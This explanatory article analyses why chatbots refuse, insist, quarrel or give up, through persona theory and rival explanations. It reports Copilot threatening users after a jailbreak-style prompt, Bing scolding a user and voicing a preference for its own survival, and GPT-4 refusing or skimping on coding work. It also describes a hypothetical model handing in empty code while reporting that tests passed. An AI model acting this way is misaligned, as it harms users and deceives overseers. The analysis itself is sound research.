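# Persona explanations of stubborn and contrarian behaviour in language models

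## What a persona explanation claims

Chatbots and coding assistants run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. They usually do what users ask, but occasionally one refuses ordinary work, insists on something false, argues with the user or abandons a task in apparent disgust. According to a persona explanation, the model does this because it is writing as a stubborn character, having learned from its training text how stubborn people write.

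*The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes an example from February 2024 involving Microsoft's chatbot Copilot. A Reddit user told Copilot that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and the legal duty to worship it, and asked to keep calling it Copilot. The user had made up both the name and the duty. Copilot typically refused, said its name was SupremacyAGI, and declared, "I am your superior and your master." When users pushed back, it threatened them with torture and death. Microsoft called the prompt an "exploit" and patched it within days.

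Copilot refused, insisted and quarrelled within a few lines of that exchange, but each of these behaviours can occur alone, and they tend to have different causes. A chatbot refuses when it declines a request that it could carry out. It insists when it repeats an assertion after the user has offered good evidence against it. It quarrels when it blames, insults or threatens the user. A chatbot can also give up, which means abandoning a task it has started, sometimes with a speech about its own failure.

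### How a chatbot is made

In pre-training, developers run an enormous collection of documents through a neural network and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which has no manner of its own and will continue a recipe or a flame war in the same style. It is also awkward to use. Understanding AI points out that a base model given the question "What's the capital of France?" may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of quiz questions are common on the web.

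Developers got round this by giving the model a transcript of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". The transcript stops where the Assistant is due to speak, so the likeliest continuation is an answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, describe a 2021 version in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). Its transcript opened with fourteen earlier conversations, all showing a helpful Assistant, so that the model would continue the pattern. Chatbots still work this way. The user's message goes into the user's part of the transcript, and the user sees whatever the model writes in the Assistant's part.

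Post-training then changes the model itself. OpenAI published the standard method in early 2022 with InstructGPT. It first trained a base model on chat sessions that people had written as examples of a good assistant's replies. It then hired 40 contractors to rank alternative replies and used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to push the model toward the replies they preferred. After further adjustment, InstructGPT became ChatGPT.

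The last influence is the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation, often hidden from the user. ChatGPT's first system prompt began by describing "Assistant" as a large language model from OpenAI. In January 2023 OpenAI reworded it to address the model directly as ChatGPT. Anyone trying to explain an odd reply therefore has four places to look: the pre-training text, the post-training, the system prompt, and the conversation up to that point.

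### Why prediction calls for characters

Knowing something about the author of a text makes its next words easier to predict. Someone completing a half-finished forum post would want to know whether the writer was a patient teacher or an irritable regular who had answered the same question many times. A model in training faces the same problem, but has to infer what the writer is like from the text alone. Base models can be very good at this. A writer for Understanding AI gave 143 words of a colleague's recent article to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta. The model named the colleague as the author, although the model predated the article.

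*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the mechanism with a small experiment. Andreas invented an encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten propositions from a single author and did not name the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. Partway through an article, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average internal state for A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time.

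The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, so no single set of beliefs predicts it. Individual articles are much more consistent, and inferring who is writing makes it possible to predict the rest of one. Andreas argues that web text has the same structure. He cautions that real models do not infer their authors so cleanly. On his account, the beliefs belong to the authors that a network imitates, not to the network as a whole.

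A persona here is a character with stable traits, values and style that a model can write as. It need not be a real person. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the longer essay, compares personas to Hamlet, whose psychology people can discuss sensibly even though he never lived.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues claim that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. They also claim that post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and that chatbot users mostly interact with this character. If both claims are right, the way to predict a chatbot's behaviour is to work out what the Assistant would do, based on the model's picture of it.

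The forum copy of *The Persona Selection Model* states this more formally. Pre-training produces a distribution over possible personas. Each post-training example is then evidence that adds weight to the kinds of character who would have given that reply and removes weight from the kinds who would not. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation in progress can shift it further. This last point is the most important for explaining stubborn behaviour, because it allows the same chatbot to be courteous to one user and scold the next without any change to the model.

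In the essay, Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chatbot does. They do not claim that a model always stays in character or that it plays the character well, and they allow that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling a piece of software.

They say that the idea is not theirs. Besides Andreas, they credit the pseudonymous writer janus, who argued in September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, that language models fit none of the designs earlier AI theorists had in mind, such as an oracle that answers questions. Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* briefly summarizes that argument, in which the model is a simulator and the characters are what it simulates. They also credit Byrnes (2024) and nostalgebraist, whose 2025 essay *the void* discusses how little the first chatbot developers had specified about the Assistant.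 Those developers asked for someone helpful, honest and harmless but left the rest of the character blank, so a model that has to write a whole person must get the missing traits from somewhere else.

### The idea as a formula

The claim fits on one line:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(character | conversation) × P(reply | character)

The sum runs over all the characters the model might be writing as. Each character's term is the probability that it is the one speaking, given the conversation so far, times the probability that it would give this reply at this point. Researchers have reached the same expression from different starting points. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a language model as a weighted mixture of better-behaved and worse-behaved components, and proves that a prompt can change the weights. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in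 *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the expression as an integral over possible speakers, each with their own emotions, beliefs and goals.

An invented example shows how the weights change. Suppose there are only two candidates, a helpful assistant with probability 0.95 and a forum scold with probability 0.05. Each sentence has a 0.02 chance of being scolding if the assistant writes it and a 0.60 chance if the scold does. The scold then contributes 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030 to the probability of a scolding sentence, and the assistant contributes 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019. If a scolding sentence appears in the Assistant's part of the transcript, the scold's probability rises to 0.030 / 0.049, or about 0.61. A second scolding sentence raises it to about 0.98.

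| Scolding sentences so far | Probability that the scold is speaking | Probability that the next sentence scolds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The right-hand column shows how one sharp sentence can lead to more. The first had a one-in-twenty chance of appearing, but once it is in the transcript, the model treats it as evidence about who is talking, and the next sharp sentence becomes more than seven times as likely. Recovery is slower because, with these numbers, a civil sentence is only about two and a half times likelier from the assistant than from the scold, so it takes nearly four civil sentences to undo one scolding one. The user's words are part of the conversation too, and an angry reply to a scolding makes the transcript look like a forum fight.

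The two characters and the 0.05 assigned to one of them are illustrative, and nobody has measured either in a chatbot. The mechanism also isn't specific to rudeness. Understanding AI uses it to explain the opposite failure, in which one flattering reply makes another more likely, until the chatbot tells a user that his crank mathematics will make him rich.

The general shape has experimental support. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave post-trained models up to 128 made-up exchanges in which the Assistant answered questions as, for example, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same spirit. As the number of exchanges grew, the probability stayed low at first, then climbed steeply and levelled off, following the S-shaped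 curve that this kind of updating produces. Their fitted formula, which also covered direct changes to the models' internal activity, predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

Two details of that work are reasons not to take the worked example too literally. First, repeated evidence added up to less than the simple sum. If two scolding sentences carried only 1.4 times the weight of one, the scold in the example would end at about 0.86 rather than 0.98. Second, the experimenters asked fairly small models yes-or-no questions and supplied all the bad examples themselves. A live argument gives the model far fewer examples, though each one contains more information.

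Kang and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of dialogue. The base models found human replies about as probable as their own, as a model of the whole range of human speakers should. The post-trained versions assigned high probability to their own replies and much lower probability to human ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the conversation. If that were strictly true, the conversation would barely change the probability of the scold persona, and quarrels would not escalate as they do in the example. But the models that Bigelow and colleagues tested were also post-trained, and context still affected them strongly. *The Assistant Axis* also measures "persona drift", a slide away from the usual Assistant. Post-training probably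 makes the Assistant much more likely than other personas at the start of a conversation, but what follows can still change those odds.

### Rival explanations and how to tell them apart

A theory about characters can be flexible enough to explain opposite results. In the comments under *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, one reader raised this objection to its best-known evidence, the finding that models trained to write insecure code can become malicious in general. The reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would also have seemed to succeed if the models had stayed harmless. One of the authors replied that the code was too egregious to pass for carelessness, and pointed to another experiment, in which training on archaic bird names led a model to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. The reader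 agreed that the theory could less easily have explained the opposite result in that experiment, but still held that predictions made in advance would be worth much more than explanations afterwards.

Often the only evidence for a single incident is a screenshot, so it helps to state in advance what a persona explanation predicts. First, traits should appear together. A model writing as a forum veteran should show his condescension and pet phrases as well as his refusal to help. Second, the behaviour should depend on the kind of conversation, so the same request should get a different response in a different kind. Five other explanations make different predictions. They can also combine with a persona explanation, when one of them accounts for how the behaviour starts and a persona accounts for why it continues.

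**A hidden instruction.** The system prompt may have told the model to behave that way. The decisive test is to run the same conversation without the instruction and see whether the behaviour goes away. If that isn't possible, timing can help distinguish the two explanations, because an instruction can act from the first reply and affects many users on the day an operator changes the text, while drift in character builds up within a conversation. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting praise of Hitler on the social network X. The company blamed a code change that had added instructions, including one that Grok should not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The version of Grok on xAI's own website did not behave the same way. That fits a hidden instruction, though the website version also lacked the live feed of users' posts that may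 have encouraged the behaviour on X. The quoted instructions did not mention Hitler, so a persona explanation could still help explain why the model went beyond them.

A stubborn or contrarian reply may be a habit from post-training. Graders may have rewarded a certain kind of reply, such as a standard refusal, until it became a reflex. Such a reflex comes out in much the same words for the same kind of request, whatever the tone of the conversation, and brings no other traits with it. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, then answered "No", then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias toward "No" on simple arithmetic questions. A habit is the natural reading, because no recognisable sort of person talks like that, although they suggest that the model may have been trying to reconcile two conflicting pictures of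 the Assistant.

The cleanest way to separate a model's character from its habits is to remove the character and see how the model behaves. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with fiction. It turned 40 books and scripts into simulated story worlds, had six models play the characters, and compared each character's action at 3,846 decision points with what the model produced without the persona. Interviews inside the stories confirmed that the models kept to their personas throughout, yet the stories all drifted from the originals in the same direction, becoming flatter and cooler and leaving tensions unresolved. A model's default habits can evidently affect its behaviour even while it keeps to a persona. In fiction, at least, those habits tend to avoid conflict, so they are a more plausible explanation for a bland refusal than for a heated argument.

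A model may insist on something untrue out of **sincere false belief**, because its training text was wrong or out of date. Marks and colleagues compare this to a character in a novel who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. The digits may also be a coded message to the reader, and only in that case has the author stopped writing the character as well as they can. A false belief in a chatbot can be told from a persona by asking the same question in a different setting, such as a plain quiz or the voice of another character. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time but corrects it when shown a reliable source, it was misinformed. If it answers correctly as soon as the voice changes, it had the information and the character was withholding it. A false belief explains the assertion, but not why a chatbot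 would call the user a liar for disputing it.

**A technical fault** may cut off a reply, lose part of the conversation or feed the model garbled text. Faults depend on technical conditions, such as length or a particular string of characters, and they recur even when the subject is harmless. An assistant that stops at the same length in every long file has probably hit a limit, even if it seems to have given up. Faults can also produce text that nobody would write in that situation. When a user's entire message to Claude Opus 4.5 was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, a placeholder that programmers use, the model responded with many lines of code, apparently because it had mistaken the transcript for part of a program. A fault alone is unlikely to produce a long, coherent tirade, but it can set one off. For example, a tool that fails ten times in a row creates a scene in which a person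 might well lose their temper.

A rival explanation is that the model has **a goal of its own**, meaning a preference about future states that guides its choice of actions across different situations. This rival has the most at stake and is the hardest to establish, because characters have goals too. A forum veteran who says "write it yourself" may want newcomers to learn. Stronger evidence that the goal belongs to the model would be an aim that persists when the character changes, with the means changing to suit. Suppose a coding assistant tells a user to write his own code. If it was playing the veteran, it should do the work once the conversation reads like an exchange between colleagues. If the model itself had a goal of avoiding the work, it would still avoid it when playing a friendly colleague, perhaps by handing in an empty function and reporting that the tests had passed. Marks and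 colleagues leave open whether models have any such goals outside their characters. A rude refusal would be weak evidence of one, since a capable system with that goal would have reason to hide it.

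## Two chatbots that insisted on the wrong year: Bing in 2023 and Gemini 3 in 2025

In early February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It ran on a new OpenAI model, could search the web, and had the internal code name Sydney. Microsoft gradually gave people access from a waiting list, and some soon posted screenshots of the chatbot quarrelling with them. The best-known quarrel was about what year it was. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 had much the same argument with an AI researcher, but outdated training data explains far more of Gemini's behaviour than of Bing's.

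### The Bing exchange

The transcript came from a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver. Willison (2023) reproduced most of it in *Bing*, a post on his software blog. He considered whether the screenshots were fake and decided they probably weren't, because they resembled what other users were reporting.

The user began by asking where "avatar" was showing that day. Bing took this to mean the 2009 film, so the user named the sequel, *Avatar: The Way of Water*. Bing replied that the sequel was not out yet and would open on December 16, 2022, although it had been in cinemas for about two months. The user asked for the date, and Bing correctly gave it as February 12, 2023. It then got the order of the two dates wrong, saying, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022" (Fortune, 2023).

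The user asked how 2022 could be in the future if it was now 2023. Bing agreed that it couldn't, but resolved the contradiction by changing the date rather than admitting that the film was out. It apologised, said it had meant to write February 12, 2022, and told the user to wait about ten months for the film.

When the user repeated that it was 2023, Bing suggested checking the date on a device. The user said that their phone showed 2023, and Bing replied that the phone might have the wrong settings or a virus. The user suggested that Bing was new and had made a mistake. Bing said that it had been around since 2009, which is true of the search engine but not the chatbot, and that it could consult the web, the news and the calendar. These replies were patronising but not yet hostile, and each ended with a smiling emoji.

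Bing's tone changed when the user wrote that it was wrong and should trust them. Bing replied that the user was the one who was wrong and should trust Bing, said it did not appreciate the argument, and added, "You are wasting my time and yours." Asked why it sounded aggressive, it said it was being assertive and called the user unreasonable and stubborn. The user then mistakenly offered to give Bing reasons to believe that the year was 2022, which was Bing's own position. Bing still refused, saying that the user had been "wrong, confused, and rude" and that it had been "a good Bing". By this stage it was opposing the user regardless of what the user said about the date.

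The user said they had meant well, and Bing accused them of trying to deceive and annoy it. When they asked how they could help it believe them, Bing gave them three choices: admit the error and apologise, drop the subject, or start a new conversation with a better attitude. It said it would otherwise end the conversation itself. The first two choices appeared as buttons under the message.

### Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3

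AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Gemini 3 in November 2025. According to his account, quoted in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model denied that the year was 2025 and kept giving reasons why he must be tricking it. When he showed it articles and images from 2025, it said he had made them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and explained what the "dead giveaways" were. When he gave it Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as proof that those were fake too.

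Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google search tool. With the tool on, Gemini 3 searched the web and concluded that he was right about the year. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) adds that the model expressed astonishment and apologised, and that its pre-training data ran only through 2024. Karpathy thought he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, so the developer's instructions may not have given the model the right date either.

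He had supplied correct evidence throughout, but the model treated him as suspect and changed its answer only after finding evidence in a search it ran itself.

### How much outdated data explains

The simplest explanation for both disputes is that each model was trained on documents up to a certain date, nobody told it how much time had passed since then, and it gave more weight to its training data than to what the user said. This explanation doesn't involve a persona.

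This fits Karpathy's case well. In training data that ends in 2024, almost everything with a later date is a forecast, a story or a misprint, so the model has some reason to treat an article from 2025 as fiction. A pasted article is also much easier for a user to forge than a page of search results. A model that is merely misinformed should correct itself when it sees a source it treats as reliable, and Gemini 3 did.

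Other people found the same belief in Gemini 3 without arguing with it. Alice Blair, in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), described using it to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI. In the summary of its reasoning that Google shows users, Gemini 3 treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and doubted that GPT-5 was a real model, although its system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. Its reply gave the editing suggestions she had asked for and didn't mention these doubts.

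In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported similar reasoning even when the model had search results. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 gave the right name and a short explanation, but its reasoning had included the suspicion that the news pages from 2026 were satire or came from an alternate reality. Its reasoning about a question on the vice president included the suspicion that someone was testing whether it could treat invented news as real.

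These later examples show that search did not always end the model's disbelief, so an old cutoff date can't be the whole explanation. Blair guesses that Google trained the model too heavily on test-like exercises, which left it too ready to assume that any situation is a test. A commenter under *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the cause was training against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads and often depends on getting the model to believe something odd. Nobody outside Google can check either guess. Both explain the disbelief as a habit from post-training, without assuming that the model has a suspicious character.

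An older Gemini model also believed it was 2024, but it was apologetic when questioned. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the model had called dates in 2025 "far in the future" and blamed the clock on the user's machine. When the user asked what day it thought it was, the model replied "You are absolutely right! My apologies" but then repeated the mistake, saying that April 3, 2025 was only about a year away.

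| Case | What the user did | How the chatbot treated the user |
|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | Contradicted it at least five times | Blamed the phone, then scolded |
| Gemini 2.5, April 2025 | Asked what day it thought it was | Apologised and kept the wrong year |
| Gemini 3 with Karpathy, November 2025 | Argued and showed it articles and images | Accused him of faking them |
| Gemini 3 with Blair, November 2025 | Asked for help with editing | Helped, with doubts only in its reasoning |
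| Gemini 3, February 2026 | Asked about current events | Answered, with doubts only in its reasoning |

The wrong year evidently doesn't produce hostility by itself. In both hostile cases the user argued with the model. A persona explanation would predict that, but so would the fact that a model can't call evidence fake until someone presents some. If the year were 2024, an article from 2025 would have to be fake or mistaken, so Gemini's accusation in Karpathy's case requires little personality to explain once the false belief is in place. Bing's scolding doesn't follow from its belief in the same way, because the date has no bearing on whether the user has behaved badly or owes anyone an apology.

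The date itself is also harder to explain in Bing's case. Users had extracted what appeared to be Bing's system prompt, which gave sometime in 2021 as the end of the model's internal knowledge. A model falling back on its training data would have had little reason to settle on 2022. Bing also had access to the correct date and gave it when a user asked directly, as The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) pointed out. Its information about the film, however, was out of date. Bing's claim that the film was "not yet released" would be true if the year were 2022, so most likely the old information caused the mistake about the film, and Bing then gave the wrong year to defend that mistake.

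Developers can address some of these errors in the system prompt. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 about two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on June 9, 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. According to the notice, these events came after the end of Claude's training data, so the notice is Claude's only source for them. It also states that Claude confirms the events if asked, "doesn't deny the suspension happened", and checks for newer information when it can search. A bare date in the system prompt had not been enough to correct Gemini 3. This notice also explains why the model has no memory of the events, but it can only help with events that someone thought to include.

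### Why a model stands by its first answer

Bing had the right date in the transcript and still defended its claim about the film. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured a tendency that may have contributed. The group, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, wanted to know why language models can be stubborn about an answer but abandon it when someone challenges it.

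Their main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. After Gemma answered, it received advice attributed to another language model and then gave a final answer. The experimenters invented this adviser, chose whether it agreed, disagreed or offered no opinion, and told Gemma the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. They also controlled whether Gemma could see its own first answer, replacing it with "xx" in the transcript in half the conditions. Human volunteers' first answers couldn't be hidden this way, because they would remember them.

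Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. The difference was larger when the adviser disagreed, with rates of 85.0% when the answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. When the adviser offered no opinion and the first answer was visible, Gemma never changed its answer. Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence, which the experimenters measured from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, even though that answer contained no new information about the city.

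Kumaran and colleagues then tried to rule out two mundane explanations. The first was that the model simply copied whatever answer it saw. They gave it an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. It abandoned these planted errors 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so its answers still depended on the question. The second was that text in the conversation always outweighs knowledge from training. They invented cities and latitudes, and put both the first answer and the evidence for it in the prompt. The effect remained. It disappeared only when they told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model.

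| Experiment | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| City latitudes, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| City latitudes, opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, all facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Gemma was also too easily swayed by disagreement. The right amount to be swayed follows from Bayes' rule, which combines the model's confidence with the adviser's accuracy. Suppose the model is 80% confident in answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. The probability of B should then be

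(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

so the model should keep B with less confidence. With its first answer hidden, Gemma usually switched in this situation unless its initial confidence was above about 0.96. Even when it knew that the adviser was right only half the time, which makes the advice worthless in a choice between two answers, it usually switched if its confidence was below 0.77. On average, with the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

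Kumaran and colleagues attribute the stubbornness to a drive for self-consistency and suggest that the oversensitivity may come from training on human preferences, which can reward deference. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, also stuck to answers they could see. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all, so it could not serve as a test.

Each time Bing repeated that it was 2022, it added another of its own answers to the transcript. If one visible answer can cut changes of mind by more than half, several might cut them further, but Kumaran and colleagues tested only a single round of advice. Their models chose between set options and had no opportunity to be rude, so the experiment shows that a model can be stubborn without any display of temper. Personas may still matter, because the effect depended on who had supposedly given the first answer. A persona or a trained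 habit of agreeing with oneself would explain that dependence equally well.

### A character improvised in conversation

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers an explanation for behaviour like the scolding and uses Bing as an example. It first appeared in May 2023, three months after the Bing episode, and Nature published it that November. In the researchers' view, a chatbot plays a part that starts with the developer's description and then changes with the conversation, because everything either side writes adds to the description or overrides it. A user can therefore lead a chatbot into a very different part without meaning to.

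They compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a role in advance, and they explain the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person answering the questions picks an object at the start, but a chatbot doesn't have to. It produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out more objects. If the guesser gives up, the chatbot names something that fits. If the guesser then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start.

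Shanahan and colleagues think that characters work in the same way. This idea underlies the weighted sum over characters in the previous section, though they don't claim that the model stores the characters anywhere. They also note an exception, which is that a chatbot commits to its object if it writes it down in a hidden monologue. Gemini 3 writes hidden reasoning before it replies, so it could conclude there that a newsletter was fiction and then answer its author as a helpful editor.

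Bing's wrong year looks a lot like the object in the guessing game. Bing had already written that the film wasn't out and would open in December 2022. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing produced a date that fitted those claims and dismissed its earlier conflicting statement as a slip. Bing need not have believed all along that it was 2022.

Shanahan and colleagues also propose a way to sort false statements by regenerating the reply many times. The answers will vary if the chatbot is making something up, but stay roughly the same if it learned wrong information in training. Their example of the second kind is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which names France, the 2018 winner, as champion. They describe it as playing a knowledgeable person from 2018. Karpathy's Gemini fits this description, as a knowledgeable person from 2024. Bing gave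 two different years within a few messages, which is closer to making things up. In the World Cup case, though, the role-play description adds little to the simpler explanation that the model's training data is out of date, because both predict the same wrong answer.

Role-play explains more when a chatbot claims to want something. Bing told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its instructions, that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the training text would lead one to expect this. Most of the speakers who say "I" in that text are humans, who fear death and say so when threatened. Science fiction adds many machines that turn on people to save themselves. A model playing either kind of character will talk about survival, but on their account the model itself has no wish to survive.

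They also ask what such a chatbot would be trying to preserve. It might be the computers it runs on, all its current conversations, this one conversation, or a saved record from which someone could restart it later. A person who fears death doesn't face a similar question. On the role-play account, there is no fact about which answer is right until the character says something that rules out the others.

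Shanahan and colleagues say that none of this makes such a chatbot safe. If it can send email or use a bank account, it could do real damage while playing a character that wants to survive. Their account may not fully apply to Bing, because it concerns base models and they say it is unclear how well it holds after reinforcement learning. They cite earlier experiments in which some training on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often. They base their claim that the underlying model has no goals of its own on how such models work, and they report no experiment that tests it.

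### Why the character was a scold

A conversation can steer a model toward a particular character only if something in it suggests that character, and the user, Curious_Evolver, stayed civil and was curt at worst. One sharp reply from Bing makes another more likely, but the first still needs an explanation.

*the void*, nostalgebraist's essay on the underspecified Assistant, suggests an answer. According to the summary in *Jan's Shortform*, no helpful AI assistant existed when developers first asked a model to predict what one would say, so the training text contained no record of one. The character became more definite as people wrote about chatbots and newer models were trained on those descriptions. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist added that most of the noticeable traits of today's assistants came either from early, perhaps thoughtless, choices by developers or from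 the model's attempts to fill in what the developers had left out.

Bing's leaked instructions left most of its character's traits undefined. Several people obtained effectively the same text by different methods, so it was probably genuine. It gave detailed rules about searching, bold type, copyright and suggested user replies, but included little about manner. It required Sydney's replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and its reasoning to be "rigorous, intelligent and defensible". It described Sydney as identifying as Bing Search, "not an assistant". It had no rule for what to do when a user said Sydney was wrong. Sydney's behaviour in that situation most likely came from arguments in the training text, and people arguing online about facts seldom concede gracefully.

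ChatGPT had been public since the end of November but had produced far fewer alarming screenshots than Bing. Willison suspected at the time that this was because OpenAI had trained its model on human feedback, while Microsoft had relied on written instructions alone. That may be too simple, since a comment under the LessWrong post *Bing Chat is Blatantly Aggressively Misaligned* quotes a launch presentation in which Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering team, described the training process at some length. If Microsoft did train the character less thoroughly than OpenAI had, the persona account implies that it would drift more easily.

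One reader of *the void* doubted that the assistant is still so empty. The reader pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude on a long description of its character and checks replies against it, so Claude starts with much more than three adjectives. The reader also thought that a model's final character may differ from the one its developer described. The essay's argument is more convincing for Sydney in early 2023 than for Gemini 3, which Google built after nearly three years of experience with chatbots and which argued mainly about the evidence.

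Bing's instructions were presumably much the same for every user, but its moods varied a great deal, so the instructions can't fully explain the moods. Understanding AI recounts that the chatbot encouraged the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose to leave his wife during a two-hour conversation. When another user told it that it couldn't remember earlier conversations, it wrote a long lament about its lost memories. Shanahan and colleagues would call these familiar roles. The rejected lover in a love triangle, for example, is a stock character that a conversation about love can bring out.

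Bing's writing style hardly changed with its mood. The lament has many sentences beginning "I feel sad because", the scolding has a similar run of short parallel sentences about the good chatbot and the bad user, and both are full of emoji. A scold and a mourner would not normally write so much alike, so these features are more likely to come from a habit of the model or from its instructions than from either character. A persona explanation is best kept for Bing's attitude toward the user, which did change with the conversation.

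Bing had also scolded a user before the argument about the film. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, pointed to a complaint posted on a Microsoft forum on November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A user in India had been testing a new Bing chat mode, which argued with him about an imaginary battle between its creator and someone called Sophia. It told him, "You are either ignorant or stubborn." So the scolding did not depend on a mistake about the date, and Bing can't have learned it from reports about ChatGPT. Microsoft could have removed the chatbot's instructions to check whether they caused the scolding, but its public response in February was to restrict how people could use the chatbot.

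## Coding assistants that would not do the work: GPT-4 in 2023 and Cursor in 2025

Gemini 3 expressed doubt about the year even when its system prompt gave the right date. In late 2023, by contrast, some ChatGPT users suspected that OpenAI's GPT-4 was responding to the date, doing less work in December because people do. Later experiments with dates count against that idea. Another well-known refusal, by the coding assistant Cursor in March 2025, has a firmer explanation, because the company revealed that a hidden instruction caused it.

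### The complaints about GPT-4

On the day after Thanksgiving 2023, ChatGPT told a user to fill in the rest of some data themselves, according to Science Times (2023). Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, wrote around the same time that his informal tests suggested GPT-4 might have become lazy. CIO Dive reports his impression that the model could still carry out tasks but prompted users to do the work.

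Aider (2024), the website of a tool that lets language models edit a programmer's files, says that the preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo often left out code and put comments such as "implement method here" in its place. It calls these comments homework assignments.

On December 8, OpenAI (2023) posted that it had heard the complaints about GPT-4, had not updated the model since November 11, and had not made it lazier on purpose. In other posts, quoted by CIO Dive, the company said that training chat models is "not a clean industrial process". It explained that two training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities and refusal behaviour, and that a change can be hard to detect because it may affect only some prompts.

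OpenAI had said only that the model had not changed since November 11. One person replying asked how a model could behave differently if nobody had changed it. The preview version of GPT-4 Turbo dated from November 6, so by Thanksgiving people had been using it for less than three weeks and may have been noticing habits it already had. If so, the laziness came from post-training, and the time of year was a coincidence.

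A company can also change how a model behaves without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how users complained in spring 2026 that the company's coding assistant had got worse. Anthropic found three causes. It had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. These changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. OpenAI's brief statement did not rule out such a change.

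Another possible explanation was cost. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* points out that shorter replies save OpenAI money. That would give the company a reason to tolerate laziness, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI caused it, and OpenAI said it hadn't.

### The winter break hypothesis

One reply to OpenAI's post suggested that the model might be less useful in winter if it imitates people and its system prompt includes the date, since about 90% of people live in the northern hemisphere. Mike Swoopskee, another ChatGPT user, proposed that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year. This idea became known as the winter break hypothesis.

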